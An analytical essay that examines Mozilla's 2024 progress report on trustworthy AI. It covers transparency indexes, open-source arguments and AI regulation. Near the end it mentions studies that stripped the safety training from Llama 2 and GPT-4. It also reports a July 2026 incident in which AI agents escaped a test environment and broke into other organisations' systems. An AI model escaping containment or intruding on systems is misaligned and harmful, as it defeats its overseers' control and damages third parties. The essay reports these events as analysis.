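# Mozilla's 2024 report "Accelerating Progress Toward Trustworthy AI" and its assessment of its own progress

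## What is the report, and what did it say had changed since 2020?

Mozilla's *Accelerating Progress Toward Trustworthy AI*, published on 22 February 2024, is a progress report on a plan to change how companies build and sell artificial intelligence. Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox web browser, published the plan in December 2020 as a white paper titled *Creating Trustworthy AI*. ChatGPT and other generative AI systems, which produce text, images or computer code on request, had appeared since then, and Mozilla wanted to assess what had got better, what had got worse and what to do next. Mozilla uses "trustworthy AI" to mean AI that people build and deploy in ways that support accountability and agency, and that advances individual and collective well-being.

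When the report came out in 2024, Mozilla was a group of organisations headed by a nonprofit, the Mozilla Foundation. The Foundation made grants, ran public campaigns, lobbied governments and owned the Mozilla Corporation, which makes Firefox. The group also included Mozilla Ventures, a fund that has invested in start-ups since late 2022, and Mozilla.ai, a company started in early 2023 that builds open source AI tools for developers. Mozilla therefore assessed progress as a funder, investor, software maker and lobbyist, and much of the work it assessed was its own. In June 2026 a new nonprofit, Mozilla.org, took over the companies and the trademarks, according to Mozilla's own wiki. The Foundation still makes the grants and appoints most of the Mozilla.org board, and in Mozilla's *The web is evolving. So are we* (2026), Mark Surman, the group's president, stressed that every part stays under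 the Foundation's umbrella.

### The 2020 plan

Mozilla introduced the 2020 paper as closer to an action plan than to conventional research, with code to write, projects to fund and laws to pass. The paper was about consumer technology such as social networks, search engines, online shops and smart speakers. Mozilla's campaigns at the time, about YouTube's recommendations and Amazon's video doorbells, suggest that it had products like these in mind rather than chatbots.

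The plan was based on two principles, agency and accountability. In Mozilla's *Request for comment*, published with the first draft in May 2020, they differ mainly in timing. Agency is people's control over how AI affects them, and designers have to build it in beforehand. Accountability comes afterwards, when companies answer for the harm their systems cause because customers can demand better and governments can enforce rules.

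Mozilla put monopoly and centralisation at the head of its seven challenges. Only a handful of giant companies had the resources to build AI, it argued, and this stifled competition. Next came data privacy, because companies often build AI on data that they collect invasively, and then bias and discrimination, which fall hardest on marginalised groups. Mozilla also complained that many companies do not explain how their systems work, and that an industry in a hurry never questions the assumptions it puts into its products. The exploitation of workers and the environment shared one entry, which took in both the hidden labour of maintaining AI systems and the energy and natural resources they consume. Safety and security, meaning attacks by people who exploit AI systems, closed the list. (Mozilla's launch post spoke of eight challenges. The landing page for Mozilla's *Trustworthy AI White Paper*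 (2020) gives the climate a separate bullet, which probably explains the extra one.)

The remedy had four parts, which Mozilla later called levers: areas in which it wanted to see change. They formed the backbone of its theory of change, a written account of which actions should lead to which results. Under each lever Mozilla set out four signs of progress, after the words "We'll know we are making progress when". These 16 outcomes are the nearest thing to a yardstick that Mozilla gave itself. In condensed form they run:

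| Industry norms | Technology and products | Consumer demand | Regulation and incentives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 Best practices emerge and change what is normal in the industry | 2.1 New technologies and ways of governing data become building blocks | 3.1 Trustworthy AI products reach new markets and groups of people | 4.1 Governments gain the vision and capacity to regulate AI |
| 1.2 People who build AI learn to think critically about it, and employers want them | 2.2 Many AI products offer transparency as a feature | 3.2 Consumers think more critically about what they use | 4.2 Authorities enforce existing laws more widely, such as the GDPR, the EU's data protection law |
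| 1.3 A diverse range of people has a real part in designing AI | 2.3 Entrepreneurs and investors support alternative business models | 3.3 Citizens press companies and hold them to account | 4.3 Regulators get the data they need to scrutinise AI |
| 1.4 Investment in trustworthy AI grows | 2.4 Artists and journalists help people criticise and imagine trustworthy AI | 3.4 Civil society groups take up AI in their work | 4.4 Governments invest in trustworthy AI and buy it |

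The 16 outcomes are an imprecise measure of progress. None has a number, a starting value or a deadline, and the wording varies between versions. In Mozilla's summary of the paper, transparency should be a feature of "many" AI products. In its fuller statement of the theory of change, the word is "more", which a few new products would satisfy. For consumers, the fuller statement is more demanding: people should be willing and able to choose products based on information about their trustworthiness, while in the summary they need only think more critically. Some outcomes also measure effort rather than effect. For example, many civil society groups could take up AI (3.4) without any AI system becoming more trustworthy.

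### A draft that stayed a draft

Mark Surman, Ayah Bdeir, Lindsey Dodson, Alexis-Brianna Felix and Nik Marda wrote the 2024 report, with contributions from eighteen others. Surman was Mozilla's executive director in 2020, and two of the contributors, J. Bob Alotta and Ashley Boyd, had collaborated on the original paper, so some of the people who set the goals also judged the progress.

After an executive summary and an introduction, the report has a chapter on each lever, with parts headed "Positive Progress" and "Work to be Done". A final chapter sets out five next steps for Mozilla and five for everybody else, from software builders to investors, and an appendix describes more of Mozilla's projects. Surman and colleagues did not go through the 16 outcomes one at a time. Several appear as themes (diversity among designers, building blocks for developers, alternative business models), but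 a reader cannot look up which ones Mozilla thinks it has reached. Mozilla also renamed the lever it had called consumer demand in 2020 to "raising consumer awareness", which is easier to show, although the chapter still opens with a discussion of demand.

"Accelerating Progress Toward Trustworthy AI" is labelled "Version 0.9 - For Public Input" on its cover. Mozilla had used the same version number for a draft in May 2020, which did lead to a final version. That draft was open for comments until September, with version 1.0 due by the end of the year. About two months in, Mozilla (2020) published a summary of the criticism so far. Readers found the definition of consumer technology confusing and the examples too Western, and they wanted racial justice to be more prominent. Machine learning specialists pointed out that the draft confused transparency, which for many of them means openness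 about how developers made their technical decisions, with explainability, which is whether a model's particular prediction can be explained. Others thought the draft should have first addressed whether companies and governments should deploy some of these systems at all. Mozilla published the final paper on 15 December 2020 and said that the comments had sharpened its definitions, given racial justice more weight and brought in a wider range of viewpoints.

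In 2024 Surman and colleagues again asked for comments, by email and at a series of public events, and said they would use them to strengthen Mozilla's thinking. Mozilla seems to have published neither a finished version nor an account of the feedback. In July 2026 the web edition still carried the heading "V.09 for Public Comment", and in August 2026 the report's landing page was still inviting input. Mozilla may have moved on because a status report goes out of date faster than a plan. Still, outsiders can't read their objections to the 2024 self-assessment in print and see what Mozilla did about them, the way they could in 2020.

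### Five challenges

The introduction to the 2024 report describes how AI had gone from a specialist topic to a public obsession. Chatbots and image generators let ordinary people use AI in everyday language for the first time, investors rushed in, artists sued over the use of their work, and researchers argued about which dangers to tackle first. Surman and colleagues drew five challenges from these changes.

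Their opening complaint is about the public story. A battle between "optimists" and "doomers", they wrote, had drawn attention away from more practical approaches.

Mozilla also reported that the AI market had changed. Leading companies had stopped publishing their research and started selling access to closed models, which outsiders can use only through the owner's service. Big technology companies had meanwhile invested heavily in OpenAI and Anthropic "as a way to control the field" and to strengthen their own cloud computing businesses. The investments are a matter of record, but the motive is Mozilla's interpretation, for which it cites no source.

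A related problem was that open source generative AI had not reached the mainstream. Many models had appeared over the previous year, including Llama, Falcon and Mistral, whose trained parameters anyone could download. Surman and colleagues thought these models were promising but still too hard to use and trust. They called them all open source, though the strict definition also requires releasing the code and enough information about the training data, and letting anyone use, study, change and share all of it.

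The remaining two challenges were older. First, Surman and colleagues traced many of AI's harms to who builds the systems and how they collect and label data. Developers train most language models on text from across the web, so the models reproduce the stereotypes in it, and a workforce that lacks diversity is less likely to notice. Second, harms were spreading faster than governments could write rules and put them into effect, although the European Union had made progress on its AI Act and President Biden had signed an executive order on AI in October 2023.

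### The "AI realists"

Surman and colleagues call themselves "AI realists" and place Mozilla on neither side of the quarrel between optimists and doomers. They say they are cautiously optimistic about what AI could do and dedicated to solving harms that exist now, such as bias, discrimination and job loss. They add that many civil society groups have held this position for years.

Surman and colleagues briefly describe two camps they reject. In their account, one believes that virtually all AI, like all technology, is good and that nobody should restrict it. They link to a manifesto on the website of Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm, as an example. The other camp sees an existential threat to humanity and wants constraints which, in Mozilla's view, can limit the benefits of AI and even make existing risks worse. For this camp, they link to a *New Yorker* profile of Geoffrey Hinton,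 a pioneer of neural networks who has warned about where they may lead.

People who worry about catastrophic risk would dispute this portrait. Many would say they want to limit a small class of very powerful systems and leave most uses of AI alone, and that they expect as much good from it as Mozilla does. They would also deny that anyone has to choose between addressing present and future harms, since independent testing and legal liability help against both. They could fairly add that calling a danger a "fear" doesn't show that it is small.

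The report also describes the second camp differently in different places. In the introduction, it consists of people who think AI might destroy humanity. In the summary of the policy chapter, the people opposite "don't regulate" are those who would leave cutting-edge AI in the hands of a few companies, and the chapter itself says makers of closed models cite "hypothetical catastrophic threats" to lawmakers. Some companies may well have used the argument that way, but a researcher can fear a catastrophe without a stake in a closed model, and the report has no category for such a person.

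Mozilla does not dismiss the worry entirely. Surman and colleagues claim that openness and transparency will reduce "both everyday and catastrophic risks", so the disagreement is at least partly about how to reduce them. They also give some credit to those "with more extreme perspectives on AI", naming the Center for Humane Technology, an advocacy group whose 2023 talk on the risks of AI drew a large audience.

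### From seven challenges to five

Mozilla was already concerned about concentration in 2020. Monopoly came first in the 2020 report's list of challenges, and Mozilla's launch post for the 2024 report included centralisation among the barriers it had already mapped. The 2024 report puts a new emphasis on closed technology, with open source as the answer to it. Its subtitle describes steps towards "openness, competition, and accountability". Agency, which was originally paired with accountability, is missing from the subtitle but remains in the definition of trustworthy AI.

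The lists also differ in kind. Most of the 2020 entries are harms that AI, or the companies behind it, cause to people, such as invading their privacy, discriminating against them, and wearing out workers. Three of the five 2024 entries (the public story, the dominance of closed models, and the slow spread of open ones) are obstacles to the kind of AI industry Mozilla would like to see. The 2024 list therefore doesn't show whether the problems on the 2020 list had got better or worse.

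Some of the problems listed in 2020 no longer have their own entries. Bias is now part of the challenge about data and workforce. Privacy, which was second on the 2020 list, comes up often in the chapters on consumers and regulation. Labour is split across several sections. The report mentions job loss in its definition of an AI realist and Hollywood's striking writers under consumer awareness. The people who label training data in countries like India and the Philippines get part of one sentence in the chapter on norms.

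The 2024 report covers the environment least well. In 2020 Mozilla wrote that AI was accelerating the climate crisis. The 2024 executive summary lists "climate solutions" among AI's benefits, and the appendix notes that one of Mozilla's funds supports projects on how AI affects issues "ranging from bias to climate change". The chapter on products has a paragraph on the enormous computing power that large models need, but the problem it describes is that small developers cannot afford the chips.

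## How did Mozilla judge progress on each of the four levers?

Surman and colleagues concluded that Mozilla and its allies had made "meaningful progress since 2020" but still had a lot to do. Their one-line verdicts on the individual levers are mostly more negative than that overall conclusion. Some of the evidence behind those verdicts has held up poorly since February 2024.

### Industry norms

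On norms, Surman and colleagues concluded that "The people that broke the internet are the ones building AI", meaning the big technology companies and the start-ups they back. Most of the progress they found was among those companies' critics. Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's Ethical AI team, lost her job in 2020 after raising concerns about bias in an early language model, and a year later she founded an independent research institute, DAIR. FAccT, an academic conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing, had worked to attract more people from under-represented groups. Surman and colleagues gave no attendance figures for it and linked to a press release from 2021.

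Mozilla's own contribution came largely through fellowships. Two of its fellows, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Abeba Birhane, appeared on *Time* magazine's 2023 list of influential people in AI for their work on open source tools for auditing algorithms, which help outsiders check how a system behaves. Birhane had found that hateful content increases with the size of a training dataset, which makes it less likely that larger models will fix toxic output by themselves. Mozilla also paid 33 institutions on three continents to teach students about the social and political side of computing. Surman and colleagues wrote that demand for people with this expertise was "incredible", but cited no source.

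Mozilla admitted that the industry was going backwards on diversity. Many American companies had promised to hire and promote more people of colour after the murder of George Floyd in 2020, but by 2023 Google and Meta were cutting their spending on such programmes. In early 2025, Meta ended its main diversity programmes and Google dropped its hiring targets.

Surman and colleagues also conceded that the industry had no settled guidelines for building AI responsibly. Their example was the Foundation Model Transparency Index, in which researchers at Stanford and other universities score AI developers on how much they disclose. The index has 100 indicators, such as whether a company reveals how much computing power it used to train its main model, and companies get a point for each one they satisfy.

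The first edition came out in October 2023 and drew criticism the same month. Lambert, Gyges and colleagues (2023) argued in *How the Foundation Model Transparency Index Distorts Transparency* that the index really measured how well a company documents a commercial product. The paper was published by EleutherAI, a group that builds open models. By their count, releasing a model's parameters and training data was worth only three points, although outsiders need both to verify much of what a developer claims. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 48 even though OpenAI had said almost nothing about how it built the model. BLOOM-Z, an openly released research model, lost points because its makers didn't report how many people it affected, which they had no way of knowing. Lambert and colleagues had a stake in this, since they had worked on BLOOM-Z or belonged to institutions involved in it. They acknowledged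 that open models had outscored closed ones despite the bias they saw.

The latest edition is worse news for Mozilla. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, reported an average score of 40.69, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 37 of 2023. Changes in method explain some of this drop. In 2024 the researchers asked companies to submit reports for the first time, which prompted companies to publish new information, and in 2025 the researchers rewrote the indicators and made several of them harder to satisfy. But some companies also disclosed less. AI21 Labs, one of the top scorers, published its computing, energy and emissions figures in 2024 but not in 2025. The share of companies that agreed to submit a report also fell from 74% to 30%, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), although Lambert and colleagues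 had worried two years earlier that companies would treat the index as a game and hire people to win it.

IBM scored 95 in 2025, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. A spread that wide is consistent with the industry having no norm, and Wan and colleagues similarly concluded that scores depend mainly on how much each company cares about transparency. Mistral lost 37 points and finished among the bottom three. Surman and colleagues had cited one of its models as reflecting open source values better than Meta's did.

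### Technology and products

Mozilla's verdict on products was that "more trustworthy AI products need to be mainstream", which is more a goal than a finding. Surman and colleagues saw open models, auditing tools and new data platforms as still only "the seeds of a better AI ecosystem".

Mozilla's main evidence was the new open models, such as EleutherAI's GPT-NeoX-20B, BLOOM and Mistral's Mixtral 8x7B. It also credited Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, with ranking the open ones so that small teams could choose between them. Mozilla's own Llamafile packages a language model as a single file that people can run on a laptop, so they don't have to send their questions to a company's servers. Mozilla also built Common Voice, a collection of recorded speech for training voice software, which covered more than 100 languages, many of which big technology companies do not support.

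Both projects address a real obstacle. However, Surman and colleagues did not report how many people used llamafile or which products relied on Common Voice, and a verdict about reaching the mainstream depends on that information.

The largest barrier Surman and colleagues described was the cost of computing. The chips for training large models could cost $30,000 each, and a model like GPT-4 needed thousands of them. Llamafile makes it easier to run a finished model but doesn't reduce the cost of training one, so they looked to governments in the US, the UK and the EU, which had begun to fund computing for public research and local start-ups.

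Trust was another barrier. When Mistral released an earlier model in September 2023, researchers found that it would give instructions for bomb-making and self-harm. The company's founder replied that safety was the job of whoever builds an application on the model. Mistral therefore appears in the chapter as an example of both progress and what was wrong.

Open models have become much more capable since 2024, but their developers still don't fully disclose what went into them. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the best open model only three points behind the best closed model on a capability index, but none of the 16 notable open releases Mozilla examined included the "data recipe" that the strict definition of open source AI requires.

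### Consumer awareness

Surman and colleagues summed up progress with consumers as "A more engaged public still needs better choices on AI." They cited surveys in which more than three quarters of consumers were concerned about misinformation from AI and fewer than 40% thought AI was safe and secure. They also cited the contracts that screenwriters and actors won after the 2023 Hollywood strikes, which limited how studios could use generative AI. These contracts covered hundreds of thousands of people and are probably the strongest evidence in the chapter, because they bind the studios. But Mozilla was not responsible for them, and they ran only until mid-2026, so the unions had to bargain over AI again within three years.

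Mozilla said that its campaigns had mobilised more than 500,000 people since 2021. Surman and colleagues listed three results, all from 2023:

- Slack, the workplace chat service, added a way to block other users.
- YouTube said it would give civil society researchers access to data.
- The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, a trade group for carmakers, called for a federal privacy law in the US.

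Only YouTube's decision has much to do with AI. Slack's feature protects people from harassment. The carmakers' statement followed a study of connected cars in Privacy Not Included, Mozilla's buyer's guide to internet-connected products. The study also led US Senator Ed Markey to write to 14 car companies about their use of personal data. It clearly got attention, but calling for a law is easy for a trade group, and an industry that faces different privacy rules in different states may want a single federal law anyway.

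The guide's methods also show how hard it is to help consumers judge AI. Mozilla's *Privacy not included* explains that its researchers relied on privacy policies, news reports and other public information rather than laboratory tests. They usually gave a product a warning label if it had at least two failings, such as selling users' data or making it hard to delete. They could also flag a product's AI as untrustworthy, but this did not count towards the label because companies disclosed too little for a reliable comparison. Mozilla had hoped in 2020 that consumers would use this kind of information to choose products, but its own specialists could not find enough of it.

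"Accelerating Progress Toward Trustworthy AI" acknowledged that most casual users of generative AI do not think critically about whether to trust it, and that there were few well-known alternatives to the popular closed tools. Part of Mozilla's response was Fakespot, a company it bought in May 2023 that used AI to detect fake product reviews. Mozilla planned to use Fakespot's technology in its other products and to use Privacy Not Included to help people make informed choices.

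Neither service still operates. Fakespot closed on 1 July 2025 because, according to Mozilla's *Investing in what moves the internet forward* (2025), it "didn't fit a model we could sustain". In June 2025 Mozilla also closed two newer AI tools, a detector for AI-written text and Orbit, a Firefox add-on that summarised web pages with an emphasis on privacy, according to Neowin's *Mozilla shuts down even more Firefox services you might still be using* (2025). Privacy Not Included lasted until 11 August 2026, according to *Mozilla's "Privacy Not Included" has sunsetted* (2026), a Privacy Guides forum discussion that links to Mozilla's closure notice. One participant said the guide had been stagnant for a long time.

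Mozilla has kept up some of this work. In October 2025, Mozilla Foundation (2025) launched an online magazine, *Nothing Personal*, with a section for privacy reviews. The first issue compared WhatsApp, iMessage and Signal. A monthly magazine can explain a few products well, but it is a poor substitute for a catalogue that people can search while standing in a shop. The person who started the forum discussion missed having such a catalogue.

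### Regulation and incentives

Mozilla was most optimistic about policy, writing, "Governments are making progress while grappling with conflicting influences." EU lawmakers had agreed in principle on the AI Act, which sets stricter rules for riskier uses of AI and separate rules for the most powerful general-purpose models. In the US, President Biden's executive order directed federal agencies to work on safety, privacy, equity and competition, and Vice President Harris had announced draft guidance on the government's own use of AI. Mozilla had given evidence to a UK House of Lords committee and submitted a statement to the US Senate's forums on AI.

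Surman and colleagues claimed that Mozilla played "a key role" in developing the AI Act. They wrote that Mozilla and its allies had successfully pushed for more transparency, binding rules for foundation models (large models that other companies build on) and specific duties for companies along the supply chain. This is plausible, since Mozilla had campaigned on the Act for years. But they did not identify a clause that changed after Mozilla proposed it, or a lawmaker who credits Mozilla with the change, so a reader can tell that Mozilla got some of what it wanted but not how much it contributed.

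Mozilla acknowledged that much remained to be done. The US still had no comprehensive privacy law. Mozilla wanted stronger enforcement of competition rules, and it urged policymakers to act faster against AI-generated disinformation because more than 40 countries were due to hold national elections in 2024. It was most concerned that new rules might favour large companies and restrict open models.

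Of the two main pieces of evidence, only the AI Act is still in force. President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, and his administration replaced the guidance on federal use of AI that April. The AI Act entered into force in August 2024, and its rules for general-purpose models began to apply a year later. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the August 2026 start of the main rules for high-risk systems, such as those employers use to screen job applicants. As of late 2026 the Act is not yet fully in effect.

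It may already have had a small effect on transparency. Wan and colleagues found that companies that had signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI scored slightly higher on the index than those that had not, but the more open companies may simply have been more willing to sign.

### The evidence against the 16 outcomes

The 16 outcomes had lacked starting values and targets. Surman and colleagues did not add them, and they gave no scores. Most of their numbers measure effort or reach, such as the 33 institutions, the 500,000 people and the 1,800 signatures on an open letter about openness in AI. They also mixed Mozilla's work with other people's. Under "Positive Progress", for example, they listed a Mozilla fellowship alongside an institute that Gebru founded, without saying that Mozilla had helped her.

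The table sorts the evidence in "Accelerating Progress Toward Trustworthy AI" by the 16 outcomes from 2020. "Well covered" means the report gives several concrete pieces of evidence, whether good or bad. "Touched on" means it gives little evidence or covers only part of the outcome. A few outcomes could reasonably be placed in the other category.

| Lever | Well covered | Touched on | Absent |
|---|---|---|---|
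| Industry norms | 1.3 Diverse people design AI | 1.1 Best practices; 1.2 Trained builders in demand; 1.4 Growing investment | None |
| Technology and products | 2.1 Building blocks; 2.4 Artists and journalists | 2.2 Transparency as a feature; 2.3 Alternative business models | None |
| Consumer demand | 3.2 Critical consumers; 3.3 Pressure on companies | 3.1 New markets and groups; 3.4 Civil society takes up AI | None |
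| Regulation and incentives | 4.1 Governments' vision and capacity | 4.4 Public investment and buying | 4.2 Enforcement of existing laws; 4.3 Regulators' access to data |

The report can cover a goal well even if Mozilla hasn't achieved it. Surman and colleagues discussed critical consumers (3.2) at some length, but concluded that most users were not thinking critically. On investment (1.4), they described Mozilla's own spending, which cannot show whether investment in trustworthy AI was growing overall. Their best evidence on artists and journalists (2.4) is in the consumer chapter, where they mention the documentary *Coded Bias* and three short films by Consumer Reports on bias in medical devices, mortgage lending and facial recognition.

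The two missing outcomes are surprising because Mozilla had good news to report on both. Surman and colleagues never mention the GDPR, the one existing law that Mozilla had singled out in 2020. Yet in March 2023 Italy's data protection authority had used it to order OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and ChatGPT was unavailable in Italy for about a month. The other missing outcome is regulators' access to data. The EU's Digital Services Act lets regulators demand data from the largest online platforms to check that they are obeying the law, but Surman and colleagues name the Act without mentioning this power. Mozilla probably left out good news as well as bad because nobody checked the report against the list of outcomes, rather than to hide failures.

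### What changed YouTube's policy?

Surman and colleagues wrote that Mozilla's campaigns were "driving meaningful changes to products and industry standards", which is a claim about cause. But for their examples, including YouTube's decision to share data, they wrote only that each change happened "following" a campaign or public pressure.

In 2020 Mozilla planned to encourage major platforms to open their data to researchers and governments. Its investigators later used data from volunteers to publish several reports on YouTube's recommendations. This research showed what outsiders could learn about YouTube without the company's help, and how much effort it took.

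But by September 2023 YouTube was also legally required to share data. Article 40 of the Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to give qualifying researchers, including those at nonprofit organisations, access to publicly available data on the platform. This duty began to apply to YouTube in late August, weeks before the announcement. Mozilla evidently knew this, because the web address of its post about the decision contains the words "voluntary becomes mandatory".

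The law is enough to explain why YouTube acted when it did, and the company would probably have opened up access in Europe without Mozilla's campaign. Mozilla may have helped earlier by showing lawmakers why researchers needed the data. If so, the success counts as progress on regulation, and Mozilla shares the credit with the other groups and politicians who worked on the law. To claim more, Mozilla would need evidence that its campaign led YouTube to go further than the law required, for instance by offering the same access outside the EU.

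### A guidepost and a map

Mozilla could fairly answer that it did not intend the report as an evaluation. Surman and colleagues hoped it would be "both a guidepost and map", helping readers argue for trustworthy AI, decide what to build or fund, and find people to work with. A list of promising projects serves that purpose better than a scorecard. Surman and colleagues were also open about problems. Tracing the effects of a campaign takes time and money that an advocacy group might prefer to spend on the next campaign.

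This is a good defence of the report's format but a weaker one of its conclusion. Surman and colleagues also wanted to "take stock of the progress", and they told readers the report showed that this progress was meaningful. Mozilla's launch post described the 2020 paper, too, as a guidepost and map, but that paper set out how Mozilla would recognise progress. One page with a sentence or two on each of the 16 outcomes would have been enough to follow it up, and Surman and colleagues had already gathered material on 14 of them.

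## Why did the report put open source and competition at the centre, and has the argument held up?

Mozilla did not mention open source in any of the 16 outcomes it set out in 2020. By 2024, Surman and colleagues had "come to believe" that open source approaches and broad market access were key to agency and accountability, the same two principles Mozilla had held in 2020.

### The argument

The case has four steps:

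1. A few companies build the most capable AI behind closed doors, which concentrates control of the technology in their hands.
2. Smaller rivals then struggle to compete, and researchers, regulators and the public can't examine the systems properly.
3. If developers release their models and tools instead, other people can inspect them, adapt them and build competing products.
4. Users therefore get real choices, which gives them agency, and outsiders can find harms and press companies to answer for them, which is accountability.

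Surman and colleagues based the first step of their argument on recent history. Google had published the design of the transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, and had given away TensorFlow, a toolkit for building AI. Other companies built on both. Surman and colleagues blamed the later retreat from open publishing on companies' wish to sell cloud services. That is probably part of the explanation, but a company that feared its competitors or worried about misuse would also have stopped publishing.

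In the third step, Surman and colleagues did not separate the openness that helps competition from the openness that helps accountability. To compete, a company mostly needs a model's weights, the trained parameters that determine its output. With these it can run the model on its own computers, adapt it or pay any hosting firm to run it. A researcher who wants to know why a model is biased also needs the training data and code. Releasing only the weights can therefore do a lot for competition but little for accountability, and this difference has become more important since the report was published.

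The report's main precedent was Mozilla's own history. According to the report, Microsoft was close to monopolising web browsers in the late 1990s, and Mozilla responded with Firefox, an open source browser that brought back competition and raised standards of privacy and security. Mitchell Baker, then executive chair of Mozilla's board, also compared the power imbalance in AI to that of the 1990s software industry in *For the sake of our digital future, open source must win*.

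Firefox shows that an open project can win users from a dominant company. But a browser costs far less to build than a leading AI model, and openness didn't keep the browser market competitive for good. Google's Chrome now dominates it, even though most of Chrome's code is open source. Google had the money to develop Chrome and the world's most popular search engine to promote it.

### The Joint Statement and the fight over licensing

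Mozilla had argued much of this publicly a few months earlier in its *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*, released on 31 October 2023, just before the British government's AI Safety Summit. The statement collected 1,821 signatures. Camille François of Columbia University drafted it with Surman and Ayah Bdeir of Mozilla, according to *Openness as Antidote*, published by Columbia's Institute of Global Politics.

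The statement acknowledges that people can abuse open models, but says the same is true of closed ones and that public scrutiny makes technology safer. It calls the idea that tight control is the only protection against large-scale harm "naive at best, dangerous at worst". That idea is easy to attack, since someone can favour restrictions on a few models without believing that restrictions are the only protection.

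The signatories included Maria Ressa, a journalist and Nobel laureate, and Bruce Schneier, a security expert, as well as senior people at Meta and Mistral, which had released open models and stood to lose from restrictions. Anjney Midha of Andreessen Horowitz also signed, although Mozilla used a manifesto from that firm's website in its 2024 report as an example of the uncritical optimism it rejected. The signatories said in the text that they disagreed about how developers should manage and release open source AI, so their signatures show broad support for openness in general rather than for a particular policy.

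Surman and colleagues specifically opposed the licensing of large language models, which they wrote big technology companies were pushing for "ostensibly as a security measure". Licensing would require developers to get official permission to build or release a powerful model. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had suggested something similar to the US Senate in May 2023. Surman and colleagues argued that, in Mozilla's experience, limiting access to new digital technologies does not make people safer.

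They did not say which experience they meant, but Mozilla's *Releasing a new paper on openness and artificial intelligence* gives the example of export controls on the encryption in early web browsers, which Mozilla calls counterproductive. The comparison suits rules that deprive ordinary people of protection better than rules for a model that could help attackers as much as defenders. A licensing rule for every language model would favour companies with large legal departments, whereas one for only the most expensive models would leave most small developers alone.

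Mozilla also objected to a narrower bill, California's SB 1047, which was introduced in early 2024 and would have imposed safety duties on developers of the largest models. In comments with EleutherAI and Hugging Face, Mozilla (2024) warned of serious harm to open source. The legislature passed the bill that August, and the governor vetoed it a month later.

### Does openness change who has power?

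Surman and colleagues linked to a paper that disputes the third step of their argument. Widder, West and Whittaker (2023) accepted in *Open (For Business)* that the most open AI systems let outsiders build on them and do some auditing. But they argued that building large systems from scratch and running them at scale takes computing power, data and distribution that corporations almost always control, and that publishing a model doesn't change who controls them.

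Widder and colleagues also argued that openness can make powerful companies stronger. A company that releases a widely used model can influence the standards others follow, and it benefits from the unpaid work of volunteers who improve its tools. It can also point to its openness when governments consider regulating it.

Mozilla conceded much of this. Surman and colleagues wrote that open source approaches "can be captured and appropriated by corporate interests" and do not inherently produce trustworthy AI. They argued that letting the public inspect and modify AI tools is a first step, and that governments should add public funding for computing and enforce competition law more strongly. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (Basdevant, François and colleagues, 2024), which Surman, Bdeir and Nik Marda of Mozilla co-wrote, soon made a similar concession about hardware.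 It said that adapting a large model can take a substantial investment in chips, so openness doesn't necessarily reduce the influence of rich laboratories.

The two sides are closer than they first appear. West works at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of big technology companies. The institute published an essay that calls meaningful openness a key component of AI in the public interest. The two sides disagree mainly about priorities. If the main barrier for small developers is access to computing power, a plan to challenge the big companies should start there, but Mozilla made openness its "guiding principle" and left most of the computing to governments. An organisation of Mozilla's size could hardly have done otherwise, given the price of chips, but its plan therefore depends heavily on funding from others.

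### Can a developer take back a release?

Safety researchers object that a developer cannot recall a model's weights after releasing them, and that people who download the weights can remove the safeguards. Basdevant and colleagues cite *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, a 2023 report by Seger, Dreksler and others at the Centre for the Governance of AI, as an example of the case for restricting access.

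Mozilla's first reply is that people can abuse closed models as well. Two studies on the 2024 report's reading list support this. In one, researchers undid the safety training of Meta's open Llama 2, and in the other, researchers did the same to OpenAI's closed GPT-4. But the owner of a closed model can fix the weakness or cut off a customer, which isn't possible once someone has a copy of an open model on their own computer.

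Mozilla also argues that openness helps defenders, and an incident in July 2026 gives this some support. OpenAI's AI agents got out of a test environment and broke into other organisations' systems, including those of Hugging Face. Columbia IGP reports that Hugging Face couldn't work out the extent of the intrusion or contain it with closed American models, so it turned to an open-weight Chinese one. An open model therefore helped the victim of a threat that came from a closed developer. However, one incident can't show whether openness helps defenders more than attackers overall. Columbia IGP is also not a neutral observer, because it helped to launch the Joint Statement.

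A third reply, from Basdevant and colleagues, is that safety depends on the whole system, including where people use a model and what filters surround it, and not just on the model. That is sensible advice for a company building a chatbot, but it doesn't help much against someone who wants to cause harm, because that person can leave the filters out.

The rest of the argument is a judgement that the benefits of releasing models outweigh a risk nobody can undo. In March 2024, Mozilla (2024) said it would challenge arguments that models should be restricted because of "unknown unknown" security risks. The US Department of Commerce took a cautious version of the same view that July, when its telecommunications agency advised the government to monitor open models rather than restrict them for the time being. Whether that judgement is still right depends on what the models can do, which is far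 more now than in 2024.

### What counts as open?

Surman and colleagues admitted that the open source community had not agreed on a definition of open source AI. Open source is easier to define for ordinary software, because anyone with the source code can study a program and change it. An AI model also depends on its data and weights, and it isn't obvious which of these corresponds to source code.

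In February 2024, the month the report came out, Mozilla and Columbia brought together more than 40 researchers, company representatives and campaigners at the Columbia Convening to discuss openness in AI. In the resulting paper, Basdevant and colleagues divide a model into datasets, code and weights, and each of these into smaller parts. The code, for example, includes the programs that prepare the data, train the model and evaluate it. A developer can release each part more or less openly, under different licences and with different amounts of documentation. They deliberately set no minimum level of openness for a model.

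The Open Source Initiative, the nonprofit that maintains the standard definition of open source software, published a definition of open source AI in October 2024 that a system either meets or fails. The Initiative's *Open Weights Are Good. Open Source Is Better* (2026) explains that the developer has to release the weights, the training code, and either the training data or a detailed account of how the data was put together. The second option allows for data that a developer can't legally publish.

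The Open Source Initiative illustrates the difference with Olmo, a language model from the research institute Ai2. Researchers added new information to Olmo's training data and watched how the model memorised or forgot it. They could not have done this with the final weights alone. They needed the training data and copies of the model from different stages of its training, which Ai2 had also released.

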